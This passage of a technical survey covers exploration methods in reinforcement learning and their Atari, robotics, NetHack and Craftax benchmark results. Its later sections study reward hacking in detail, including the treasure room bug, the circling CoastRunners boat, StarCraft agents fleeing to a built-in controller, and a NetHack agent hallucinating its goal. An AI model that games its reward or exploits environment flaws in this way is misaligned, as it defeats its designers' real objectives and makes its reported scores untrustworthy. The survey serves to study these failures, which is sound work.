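In some of the recordings, the robot arm throws the object onto the shelf, while in others it puts the object down gently. The researchers added a penalty for removing the object from the shelf, and let the agent continue for up to 54 steps after a success so that it had to make sure the object stayed there. Random variation alone might have eliminated throws that landed only by luck, but the penalty and the extra time made the intended behavior explicit.

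### Keeping the data instead of the route

The backward algorithm uses only a few of the best trajectories from the search. Another approach keeps all the experience, good and bad, and learns a policy from it.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, did this for tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Their search ignores the task's reward. It starts with random policies and records a few features of what each one does, such as average speed. It then picks a random target for those features, finds the stored policy that came closest and tries a slightly altered copy. All the experience from the search goes into the replay buffer of DDPG, an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen by other policies.

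One test used a car too weak to drive straight up a hill. The car earns 100 points at the top but pays a small penalty whenever it accelerates, so until it first reaches the top, it scores best by staying still. The search reached the top after about 3,900 steps on average. DDPG alone reached it within 50,000 steps in 22% of trials with noise added to its actions and 42% with noise added to its network. The search usually succeeded while its policies were still random, so much of its advantage came from ignoring a deceptive reward.

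Search alone was also better than the combination on this task, because it stored its best policy and so could not lose it. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner with six controllable joints, the combination did best. It averaged 5,740 points over 20 runs, compared with 4,961 for the better version of DDPG and 2,105 for the search. Its results varied less than half as much between runs as DDPG's. Colas and colleagues found that the best buffers contained trajectories that were both varied and high-scoring. Their method cannot use PPO, because PPO has to learn from its own recent actions.

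DDPG continues to act in the environment after the search. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) removed this further interaction as well in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. In their method, an agent explores without any task reward, a program labels each recorded step with the reward for a chosen task, and a policy learns from the labelled data alone, which is called offline learning.

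Yarats and colleagues compared exploratory data from a simulated two-legged walker with data from an agent that had been training to stand. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, policies trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average. Policies trained on a single dataset nearly solved both standing and walking, but fell further short of the best possible performance on running. An ordinary learning algorithm usually beat three designed for offline use, which Yarats and colleagues attribute to the variety of the data.

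More exploration did not always produce better data. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, random actions gave better data than any of the eight exploration methods, because those methods moved the arm to useless positions outside its workspace. On Half-Cheetah, the trained policies still fell well short of the best known performance, probably because the data contained too little fast running.

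Offline learning offers less protection against lucky routes than the backward algorithm, because the policy never has to repeat its behaviour under new conditions during training. The policy can also learn a shortcut if the data contains one and the reward favours it. However, because rewards are added after the data is collected, a designer who discovered a shortcut could change the reward, relabel the same data and train again without repeating the search. Yarats and colleagues relabelled data only to teach new tasks, so it is unknown how well relabelling would correct a shortcut.

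## Benchmark results and the conditions behind them

Go-Explore's average score on Montezuma's Revenge ranges from about 44,000 to 1.7 million points, depending on the version and how much help the researchers gave the search. The table compares its main versions with average human players, earlier algorithms and GowU, the 2026 method that also searches from saved states. The algorithms' scores are averages over test games with sticky actions.

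| Method | Year | Domain knowledge | Manner of return | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 2018–2020 | – | None | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore | 2019 | No | Saved state | 43,763 | Search found no treasure |
| Go-Explore | 2019 | Yes | Saved state | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | No | Saved state | 43,791 | 6,954 |
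| Go-Explore | 2021 | Yes | Saved state | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore | 2021 | Yes | Learned policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| GowU | 2026 | No | Saved state | 196,312 | 101,972 |

Ecoffet and colleagues used as their baseline the highest score on each game among 23 earlier algorithms and variants from seven papers. They excluded papers that tested only with no-ops or reported only the highest score of a whole run. This baseline is demanding because no single algorithm had the highest score on every game.

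Domain knowledge made the biggest difference. In the 2021 results, it raised the score 40-fold on Montezuma's Revenge and 15-fold on Pitfall. The policy-based version, which had domain knowledge but no saved states, scored one-eighteenth as much as the saved-state version on Montezuma's Revenge and one-fifth as much on Pitfall.

These ratios don't measure exploration alone, because the policies that scored 1.7 million points kept scoring in levels beyond their recordings. The recordings ended at the third level, and the levels after it are nearly identical.

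The policy-based version was also at a disadvantage in Montezuma's Revenge because the researchers ended its games at the first death, while the saved-state version could use all its lives. They did this because a bug in the Atari emulator prevents a player on the last life from moving on to the next level. The policy had learned to sacrifice lives to save time, so it often reached the treasure room on its last life. The policy-based scores were still rising on both games when training stopped.

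### Averages and record games

Games in the 2021 tests could last at most 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed this limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points on Montezuma's Revenge, after about 58 hours of continuous play. The best single game in 2019, also without the limit, reached about 18 million. Neither score can be compared with the averages in the table.

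The human world record of 1.2 million is also the score from a single best game. Go-Explore with domain knowledge had a higher average score, even with the time limit. The researchers first had to fix the emulator, because the game's score counter rolls over at 1 million and the emulator counted the drop as a 1-million-point penalty.

On Pitfall, 102,571 points is 92% of the maximum. The score without domain knowledge, 6,954, is only 8% above the human average.

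GowU has the highest scores in the table among methods that use no domain knowledge. Mhammedi and Cohan trained policies from ten separate sets of recordings for each game. On Montezuma's Revenge, their scores ranged from 130,501 to 263,111, so even the lowest was about three times Go-Explore's average. On Pitfall, they ranged from 97,090 to 105,589.

GowU's search was also more efficient than Go-Explore's. On Montezuma's Revenge, its recordings averaged 98,249 points after 400 million frames per run, while Go-Explore's averaged 24,758 after 2 billion.

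The researchers still had to make some decisions about each game. The search treated the loss of a life as a dead end, and on Pitfall it did the same for any loss of points. On Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers added a rule to stop the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug. These rules give the search much less information than a map of rooms and keys would, but they are still task-specific help.

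### Eleven hard games

Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies on 11 games that researchers considered hard to explore or on which no algorithm had beaten the average human under their test conditions. The searches used shrunken images as cells, with no domain knowledge. These are the results for the nine games not in the first table:

| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Search | Trained policy |
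|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 2,630 | 1,383 | 131,216 | 197,376 |
| Bowling | 160 | 69 | 247 | 260 |
| Centipede | 12,017 | 10,166 | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
| Freeway | 30 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −4,242 | −3,660 |
| Solaris | 12,326 | 3,282 | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

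Go-Explore's policies beat the average human on all 11 games. They also beat the best earlier algorithm on every game except Freeway, where both reached the maximum score. Go-Explore outscored Agent57 on 7 of the 11 games, although Agent57 played without sticky actions.

### The claim about 55 games

Ecoffet and colleagues also report that the search found trajectories with superhuman scores, meaning above the human average, on all 55 Atari games in a standard collection. This claim is weaker than the one about the 11 games because it concerns recordings made without sticky actions. They trained no policies for the other 44 games because existing algorithms already played them well and training would have been very expensive.

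The researchers ran the search for more than the usual 2 billion frames on three games so that it would pass the average human score. Private Eye took 15 billion frames, and the final average score of 69,976 was only about 400 points above the human average.

According to the preprint, the recordings beat the best earlier algorithm on 83.6% of the games. Two reports on the published paper in *Nature* give 85.5%: UBC Computer Science's *Algorithm uses RL to break high score records on Atari games* (2021), from the department of co-author Jeff Clune, and NVIDIA's *Retracing AI's Steps*. These percentages correspond to 46 and 47 of 55 games. In the preprint's rounded scores, the recordings are ahead on 45 games, behind on 8 and level on Freeway and Pong, so the difference may be due to how the researchers counted a near-tie.

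Both percentages make the search look better than it is, because the earlier scores came from policies playing with sticky actions. A search that can reload a predictable game has a large advantage even where exploration is easy. On Q*bert, the search averaged 999,975 points, while the best earlier policy scored 26,172. On eight of the games, it averaged between 996,000 and 1 million, probably because it had reached the limit of their score counters.

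### Putting an object on a shelf

The robot-arm experiment tested Go-Explore outside video games. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a specified one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. It received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf, not for touching the object, lifting it or opening a door. The program controlled all nine joints independently over their full range, whereas researchers often restrict a robot's movements to make grasping easier.

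The search loaded saved states and explored with random movements. Ecoffet and colleagues ran it 50 times for each shelf, and all 200 runs found a way to place the object within 20 million frames. They then trained a policy from each run's recordings. A training run counted as successful once the arm placed the object in more than 98.5% of attempts over about 20 million further frames. By this standard, 198 of the 200 runs (99%) succeeded. The other two, both for lower shelves, had not succeeded after 3 billion frames.

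Two other methods found no reward. The researchers ran plain PPO five times per shelf for a billion frames, and PPO with a count-based exploration bonus ten times per shelf for 2 billion frames. The bonus method counted visits to the same cells that Go-Explore used, so the two had the same domain knowledge. After a billion frames, 50 times the budget of one Go-Explore search, the bonus method had discovered only a fraction of the cells that the search had.

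Ecoffet and colleagues looked for the point where the agents with a bonus got stuck. They divided picking up the object into three steps and examined 20 of the runs:

1. **Touch:** one finger of the gripper touches the object. All 20 runs discovered this.
2. **Grasp:** both fingers touch the object. All 20 runs discovered this too, but in 18 of them the count for grasping was at least ten times lower than the count for touching.
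3. **Lift:** the arm raises the object. Of the two runs that grasped more often, one never discovered lifting. The other did, but its count for lifting was more than ten times lower than its count for grasping.

The agents had therefore found the grasp but could not repeat it reliably, which is consistent with derailment. But PPO may also have had trouble learning the movement from so few successes, regardless of the amount of randomness. Changing only the amount of randomness would help separate the two explanations.

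GowU has since solved other robot tasks with sparse rewards. Mhammedi and Cohan used a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, and their final policies received only camera images. The policies drove in a nail in 100% of attempts, opened a door in 98% and carried a ball to a target in 95%. A four-legged robot reached the end of a large maze in 96% of attempts. For the hand tasks, the search received one extra point for first touching the hammer, the handle or the ball, and losing contact counted as failure. The extra point guided the search toward the first step, but policy training used only the original rewards.

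### Frames, computers and other unequal conditions

With domain knowledge, Go-Explore scores about 150 times the best earlier result on Montezuma's Revenge. Most earlier agents had neither the room and key information nor saved states, so the ratio reflects both the method and the extra help. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore scores 3.8 times the best earlier result, but it still uses saved states. The robot-arm experiment is a fairer comparison in this respect because the agent with an exploration bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore.

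Training budgets differ as much as the scores do. In 2021, a typical Go-Explore policy without domain knowledge took 30 billion frames, including those from its ten searches. This is 150 times the usual 200 million, but less than a third of the 100 billion that Agent57 used.

The 30 billion also omits the frames the agent would have played to return to each stored state. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because anyone using the method in practice could probably save and restore a simulator too. For tasks without such a simulator, the policy-based version gives a more realistic idea of the frames needed. It used 12 billion on Montezuma's Revenge and 10 billion on Pitfall, with domain knowledge.

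A strong exploration method can appear to fail if it is trained too briefly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) ran its own version of Never Give Up on Montezuma's Revenge for 50 million steps, and the agent found no reward. The original agent averaged 10,400 points after 35 billion frames. Some of this difference may come from the reimplementation, since no official code was available, but the original also trained for far longer.

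Frame counts are also a poor measure of computation, because a frame of random play requires much less of it than a frame used to train a neural network. In 2021, each Go-Explore search ran on one machine with 44 processors, while training a policy from the recordings took eight machines, each with one graphics card.

A comparison is fairer when only the part under test changes. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, Carlson gave TopoExplore and ordinary Go-Explore the same cells and the same published Atari settings. Carlson had tuned TopoExplore's own settings on artificial worlds and fixed them before running any Atari game. The new selection rule did not raise the score, and these precautions make that result informative.

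### Atari without saved states

Agents that always play from the start of the game have improved since 2021. Mhammedi and Cohan cite sticky-action scores for two such agents, both of which use exploration bonuses. MEME, the successor to Agent57, scored 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge and 7,821 on Pitfall. BYOL-Hindsight, a 2023 method designed to explore in unpredictable environments, scored about 14,500 and 16,200 on the same games, though Mhammedi and Cohan read these figures off a graph. Both agents beat the version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge on Pitfall, but scored far below GowU.

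Pitfall is still unsolved under stricter limits. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten games chosen for their difficulty. It played one copy of the game at a time for 200 million frames, with sticky actions, the same settings for every game, and no saved states or domain knowledge.

Wayfarer learns reusable skills, called options, that each last for many steps. One of its networks learns features that change slowly during play, which tend to indicate where the agent is in the game. For each feature, the agent learns one option that increases it and another that decreases it. Following an option can take the agent a long way in a consistent direction, whereas random actions would leave it near its starting point. A timer also changes slowly, but the agent can't control it, so the network is also trained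 as an inverse model, which encourages it to learn features the agent can control.

In Private Eye, a single option had learned after 6% of the training to reach a gun that the player needs for the case. Reaching it with ordinary actions takes about 600 correct decisions. In Pitfall, different options learned to cross a deadly puddle, get past holes in the ground and travel underground. But neither Wayfarer nor any of the three agents that Lintunen and Machado compared it with achieved a positive score on Pitfall. Wayfarer could move around the game competently but didn't find enough treasure to outweigh the penalties.

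Wayfarer's median score across the ten games was 0.69, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. It did better than two established agents that also play one copy of a game at a time, and about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and plays several copies in parallel. After 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median was 2.5 times that of a version without options, but its mean was only 1.2 times as high.

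### NetHack and Craftax

Atari games have fixed maps, so a route the agent finds in one episode will still exist in the next. NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, generates new dungeons for every game. Craftax combines ideas from NetHack and the survival game Crafter, and runs much faster on modern hardware. The player has to gather materials, make tools and fight through nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies, which takes many thousands of steps. Craftax also generates a new world each time, so an archive of places from one world would be of little use in the next, and an agent needs skills that work in all of them.

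Craftax was still unsolved in November 2025, when *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reported that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward, or about 41 out of 226 points. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), no algorithm trained on the game was known to have got beyond the first four levels. One of these, the Gnomish Mines, is completely dark at first, so the agent has to place torches before it can explore. Diamonds make up about 0.5% of the blocks there.

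Novelty bonuses have had mixed results. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) trained several agents on Craftax for a billion steps each. RePPO, a modified form of PPO with no exploration or entropy bonus, did about as well as agents with those bonuses. Random network distillation did worse without its entropy bonus. But on Craftax-Classic, a related version of the game, an agent trained without any task reward in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) unlocked more achievements than agents trained with random network distillation or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

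### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains. Feedback is sparse, because an agent may have to try many actions before it completes a level.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a search program that needs no training. It divides each screen into objects and tries actions on the most visually prominent ones first. It records every state it reaches in a graph, with the actions that lead from one state to another. Like Go-Explore's archive, the graph lets the program continue from known states where it still has actions to try. On the preview version of ARC-AGI-3, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels across six games and came third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of the language-model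 agents of the time.

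## Shortcuts that exploration has found in games

Ecoffet and colleagues discarded most of Go-Explore's highest-scoring recordings on Montezuma's Revenge instead of using them as demonstrations, because their points came from a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse".

### The treasure room curse

In the treasure room at the end of a level, a particular sequence of actions prevents the game from moving the player on. The player can then stay there indefinitely while 1,000-point gems keep appearing.

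The search found this sequence by acting at random. In the version without domain knowledge, the highest-scoring trajectory used the bug in 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level.

The program needs to trigger the bug by luck only once, because the bug is still active when the program reloads the saved state. Each later burst of exploration from that state can collect more gems. An agent that always started from the beginning would have to learn to trigger the bug in every episode.

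The archive keeps the highest-scoring route to each cell, so routes that trigger the bug then replace others throughout the room. Suppose the stored route to one of these cells has 20,000 points. A trajectory that has triggered the bug can pick up a gem and return to the same cell with 21,000. It is longer, but it replaces the stored route because the archive compares scores before lengths. The next gem raises the score to 22,000, and the route is replaced again. A trajectory that has moved on to the second level must find new keys and treasures to add to its score, which takes many more precise actions than crossing a room.

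Each replacement also makes the program more likely to return to the same cell, because it resets the count of how often the program has chosen that cell. With this experiment's settings, a cell seen 10,000 times and chosen 100 times has a selection score of about 1.01. A reset raises the score to about 4.17, so one extra gem makes the program roughly four times as likely to choose the cell next.

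These replacements can also destroy progress, because a state with the bug active cannot lead to the second level. Once it has replaced the ordinary state in a cell, the search can no longer leave the room from that cell. Only one of the 100 runs completed the second level. The bug may have contributed, but progress was slow anyway, since the runs that completed the first level took 640 million frames on average.

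### A filter that depended on the bug

The search's average score of 57,439 points includes points from the bug. To keep the bug out of the trained policies, Ecoffet and colleagues filtered the trajectories before choosing demonstrations. In each run, they discarded every trajectory whose level was lower than the highest level in the archive and took the best of the rest. If a run had one trajectory with 80,000 points in the first treasure room and another with 30,000 points in the second level, they would keep the one in the second level.

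This works because the bug makes it impossible to leave the room, so a trajectory that has reached the second level cannot have triggered the bug in the first. Policies trained on the remaining demonstrations averaged 43,763 points, still above the human expert average of 34,900, so the main result does not depend on the bug.

The filter would fail on a slightly different bug. If the game had kept the player in the room for an extra five minutes and then moved on as usual, the trajectory would have entered the second level with an inflated score, and the filter would have selected it as the best demonstration. The filter also can't detect the bug in the treasure room of the highest level reached, because no trajectory in the archive has left that room. Choosing demonstrations with the filter also requires the level number, which the researchers count as domain knowledge and which the search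 did not use.

Runs with domain knowledge needed no filter, since none of their highest-scoring trajectories used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight the search gives to cells in the furthest level. Once the search reaches the fourth level, cells in the first treasure room have a thousandth of their earlier weight. These runs completed 9.1 levels on average and scored 148,220 points, mostly by getting through more of the game.

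Two other factors probably helped. The level number was part of each cell, so a state from the first treasure room could never replace one from a later level. The runs also completed the first level after only 58 million frames on average, which left less time to find the bug while the first treasure room still had full weight. The preference for later levels makes old treasure rooms less attractive but doesn't remove the bug, and it works only if there is always another level to reach.

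### Death as a means of transport

In Pitfall, Ecoffet and colleagues let the search continue after the character lost a life, to allow a different trick. The character reappears at a fixed place on the left side of the screen, so if it enters a room from the right and dies soon afterwards, it skips any hazards in the middle. The researchers describe this as a form of teleportation.

In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers ended each attempt at the first death. This was partly for convenience, because a death in this game can move the character in a way that the program would mistake for a change of room. They also thought that dying only wasted time, because it returns the character to the point where it entered the room. The policy-based agent of 2021 disproved this when it learned to sacrifice lives to save time.

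The treasure room curse counts as cheating, and teleportation by death as fair play, because they affect the objective differently. A player who teleports loses a life but can end up closer to the next treasure, whereas the curse ends all progress through the game. The designers' intentions don't clearly separate the two cases. The curse is a programming error and reappearing on the left is a regular rule of Pitfall, but it's unlikely that Pitfall's designers meant death to be a shortcut across the room.

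This test depends on what the game is supposed to represent. Ecoffet and colleagues treat Atari games as stand-ins for real problems, such as a robot searching for survivors after a disaster. A robot has no spare lives, so a policy that uses death as transport would be useless or dangerous for that purpose, even if it plays Pitfall well. For a company testing a game before release, however, a search that triggers the curse would be a success, and the researchers point out that finding such bugs is commercially valuable.

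### Bugs in the emulator

The two emulator faults that affected the Montezuma's Revenge scores worked against the agent instead. One was the false penalty for passing a million points. An agent trained with that penalty would have had an incentive to stop scoring just below a million, but no earlier agent had come close to that score.

The other fault prevented a player on the last life from advancing to the next level. The researchers avoided it by ending the policy-based agent's games at the first death, which also ruled out sacrificing lives. They had allowed the same kind of trick in Pitfall, so they excluded it here because of a technical problem, not because they thought it was unfair.

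Both faults made good play look worse than it was. A designer who watches only for suspiciously high scores would miss such faults.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many from the researchers involved. It divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories, flawed rewards and flawed environments. When the reward is flawed, the agent plays within the rules, but the scoring doesn't match the goal. When the environment is flawed, the reward may be reasonable, but a bug or missing constraint lets the agent earn it in an unintended way. Fixing the problem usually means changing the reward in the first case and repairing the simulator or game in the second.

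By this division, the treasure room curse is a fault in the environment, because awarding 1,000 points for a gem causes no trouble as long as the game limits the time in the room.

The boundary between faults in the environment and faults in the reward isn't sharp. In one experiment, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space that had no edges. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers repaired the environment by enclosing the space, and changed the reward by adding a penalty for leaving it.

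### CoastRunners

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, the player is supposed to finish ahead of the other boats. The game also awards points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximize the score, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

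The reward here is dense, so the agent didn't need an archive or an exploration bonus to find the shortcut. Targets are easy to hit, and each hit reinforces the behaviour that led to it. With better exploration, the agent might have discovered how to finish the race, but it would still have circled because circling scored more than completing the course normally. By contrast, an agent that stands still in Pitfall would score more if it explored further.

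The fault lies mainly in the reward, but Dharna and colleagues add that the course layout matters. The agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or the targets were further apart, even with the same scoring rule.

### Two tricks in Q*bert

Even a search with no archive and no exploration bonus can find a rare bug. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, which improves a neural network by trying random changes to its weights:

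1. Make 798 copies of the network and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Let each copy play one game, and rank the copies by score.
3. Combine the noise from the best 50 copies, giving more influence to those with a higher rank, and add the result to the original network.
4. Repeat.

In symbols, the new weights are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln j}{\sum_{i=1}^{50} (\ln 50.5 - \ln i)}$$

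where $\theta_t$ are the current weights, $\epsilon_j$ is the noise in the copy ranked $j$, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes.

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and must complete it to reach the next level. One trained agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit without the game advancing to the next level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened.

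The trick was unreliable. The researchers tested the same network in 30 games, each starting with up to 30 no-ops, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The average was 263,242 points, about what eight games near a million would contribute alone, so it is a poor guide to how this agent usually plays. The other two training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

Like the treasure room curse, this bug is a flaw in the environment that stops the level from ending while points keep coming in. Go-Explore can preserve a single lucky find because its archive keeps the best trajectory to each cell. In the evolution strategy, however, the top-ranked copy supplies only about 8% of the combined change, however large its lead. One copy finding the bug would not have been enough to establish its use, so several copies probably had to benefit from similar changes. Go-Explore averaged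 nearly a million points on Q*bert, so its recordings may have used the same bug, although the score alone can't confirm it.

Another Q*bert agent found a trick that doesn't rely on a bug. After collecting some points, it stopped trying to complete the level and waited for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the cycle. The problem is using the score as the reward, because killing enemies raises the score even when the player has given up on the level.

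Jumping to one's death is legitimate in Pitfall when it helps the player reach treasure, but it defeats the objective in Q*bert when the player does it instead of finishing the level.

### One StarCraft II benchmark with two faults

Both kinds of flaw occur in one benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each soldier in a small battle is a separate learning agent, and the team is supposed to defeat its opponents. Dharna and colleagues report accounts from two of the researchers who built the benchmark.

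The agents received a dense reward for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units had shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to damage these shields, let them recover and damage them again instead of finishing off the enemy. The flaw was in the reward, which counted damage to the same shield many times.

In early experiments without this extra guidance, the rewards rose and the researchers thought that training was going well. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft II's built-in computer player took over and fought competently for them. The reward reflected the intended result, but the flaw was in the environment, which handed over control.

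The sparser reward removed the incentive to attack shields repeatedly, but agents could still exploit a flaw that let them win. The researchers fixed this second problem by changing what happened at the boundary. If the researchers had instead penalised agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a flawed reward, so their classification depends partly on which fix a designer chooses.

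### Watching flowers in Pokémon Red

An exploration bonus can itself be the flawed reward. Whidden trained an agent on Pokémon Red, where earning a badge may take tens of thousands of actions. The program stored shrunken images of the screens the agent had seen and gave it a bonus for each new screen that didn't closely match a stored one.

The bonus quickly got the agent out of its first room. But outdoors, the agent stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new combinations on the screen. This is a natural version of the noisy television problem. Whidden raised how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

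That threshold works much like cell size in Go-Explore. If either is too fine, a waving flower counts as a discovery. But Go-Explore gives no reward for new cells, so fine cells waste time and memory without teaching a policy to stand and watch the flower.

### Staying near the surface in NetHack

To win NetHack, a player must descend through about 50 dungeon levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Winning is so rare that it provides no useful training signal, so researchers usually reward agents for the game's score, which counts things like kills, gold and depth.

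*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked agents by number of wins and broke ties by median score. No agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. Some teams deliberately kept their agents in the top levels of the dungeon, where monsters are weaker, and some agents ended the game once they had reached a certain score. A player who stays near the surface instead of exploring can run out of food, and many characters starved.

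Ranking agents by their median score made cautious play more attractive. Suppose one agent scores 5,000 points in every game, while another scores 30,000 in 40% of its games and 1,000 in the rest. The first agent ranks higher because the second has a median of only 1,000, despite its higher average of 12,600. The competition also assigned different starting characters, some much weaker than others, and a team could raise its median by protecting the weak ones.

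Dharna and colleagues present this as behaviour that the agents learned, but people exploited the metric too. The top three places overall went to programs with hand-written rules, and Hambro and colleagues say that many teams used strategies that favoured score over progress. The fault was in the reward and the ranking, and the strategy required less exploration than playing the game as intended.

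The score is a reasonable measure in general. Hambro and colleagues report that winning games by human players average 6.98 million points, compared with a median of 5,300 for the best program in the competition. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score possible. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore reports a separate measure of progress alongside the score.

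The score can also encourage behaviour that few players would choose. A NetHack character starts with a pet that helps it fight. According to *Motif* (2023), agents trained on score alone killed the pet 99.4% of the time. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points.

### Hallucinating the goal

*Motif* also describes how stronger exploration led an agent to a shortcut that weaker agents had not found. The researchers wanted the agent to reach the Oracle, a character deep in the NetHack dungeon. The environment gave a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and no reward before that.

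Researchers created an exploration bonus from a language model's judgements. The model compared pairs of short messages that appear during the game, such as "The door opens.", and chose the one that suggested more progress. The researchers trained a reward function on these choices and used it to reward the agent as it played. Messages in the lower half of the ranking gave no bonus. The program also divided the bonus by the cube of the number of times a message had appeared in the episode, so the second appearance gave one-eighth as much as the first.

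With this bonus and the environment's reward together, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. Agents with the environment's reward alone, or with random network distillation added, made no meaningful progress. The success rate looked like a breakthrough until the researchers watched the agent play. It almost never left the first level. Instead, it did the following:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, a monster that contains a hallucinogen, appears.
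2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
4. Survive until the hallucination makes the monster look like the Oracle.

The environment then recorded a success because it checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle. Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so the fault was in the test that triggered the reward, not in the game.

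This agent found the fault, and others did not, because of how it explored. The bonus rewarded fighting and making discoveries, and an agent trained with it survived longer, so it had more chances to meet a yellow mold and learn what eating one could do. *Motif* calls the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that combining two rewards can produce a shortcut even if each produces acceptable behaviour on its own.

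When the researchers reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their general meaning, the resulting agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle instead of taking the shortcut. They also tested the original method with a stricter rule that counted a success only if the character was not hallucinating. The agent could still reach the Oracle, but less often.

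## Why wider exploration finds more shortcuts, and when it does not

The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle found its shortcut partly because it survived longer than other agents and so saw more of the game. A similar argument applies to any search that keeps the best behaviour it has found. Let $B_n$ be the set of behaviours the search has reached after $n$ attempts, $P(b)$ the proxy reward of behaviour $b$, and $V(b)$ its value by the designer's real objective. The search selects

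$$b_n = \arg\max_{b \in B_n} P(b)$$

More attempts can only add to the set, so $P(b_n)$ never falls, but $V(b_n)$ can.

Suppose a boat-racing agent can drift near the start for 200 points or finish the race for 1,000. It chooses to finish. If it then discovers that circling a lagoon earns 1,200 points, it switches to circling. Its proxy reward rises by 20%, but it stops finishing races. If it had instead discovered a faster racing line worth 1,300 points, both its score and its racing would have improved. Dharna and colleagues likewise argue that the same optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits. Their example of a breakthrough is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that broke the conventions of the game.

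The argument assumes that the search never forgets a behaviour, measures its proxy reward accurately and chooses by that reward alone. Go-Explore's archive comes close to meeting these conditions within each cell, but a neural network can forget behaviours it has learned. We also can't use the argument to estimate how likely the next discovery is to be a shortcut.

### One chance in a million

Suppose a shortcut turns up once in a million independent attempts. The chance of finding it at least once in $n$ attempts is

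$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

which is about 1% after 10,000 attempts, 63% after a million and 99.995% after ten million. A short trial would probably not reveal the problem, but a long training run probably would.

Suppose the shortcut takes two successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If every attempt starts from the beginning, both steps succeed once in a million attempts on average. If an archive saves the state reached after the first step and later attempts always resume from there, each step takes about 1,000 attempts, or 2,000 in total. In general, $k$ steps of probability $p$ take about $1/p^k$ attempts from the beginning but only $k/p$ with such an archive. Three steps of the same probability would take about a billion attempts without the archive and 3,000 with it.

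This calculation assumes that the probabilities stay fixed and that the program can restore the intermediate state exactly. The state must also have its own cell, or a higher-scoring route may replace it. A real archive also divides its attempts among many cells. If only one selection in 11 went to the intermediate state, as in the earlier example of frontier cells, the second step would take 11,000 attempts, bringing the total to 12,000, which is still about 80 times smaller than a million.

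An archive also speeds up the search for legitimate solutions. If a solution has ten steps that each succeed once in a thousand attempts, finding it would take $10^{30}$ independent attempts but only 10,000 with an archive. An archive gives no such speedup for a bug that depends on a single one-in-a-million action, so it could help with a long legitimate solution more than with a short exploit. It still makes some shortcuts much easier to find, such as the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge.

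### When a proxy is hackable

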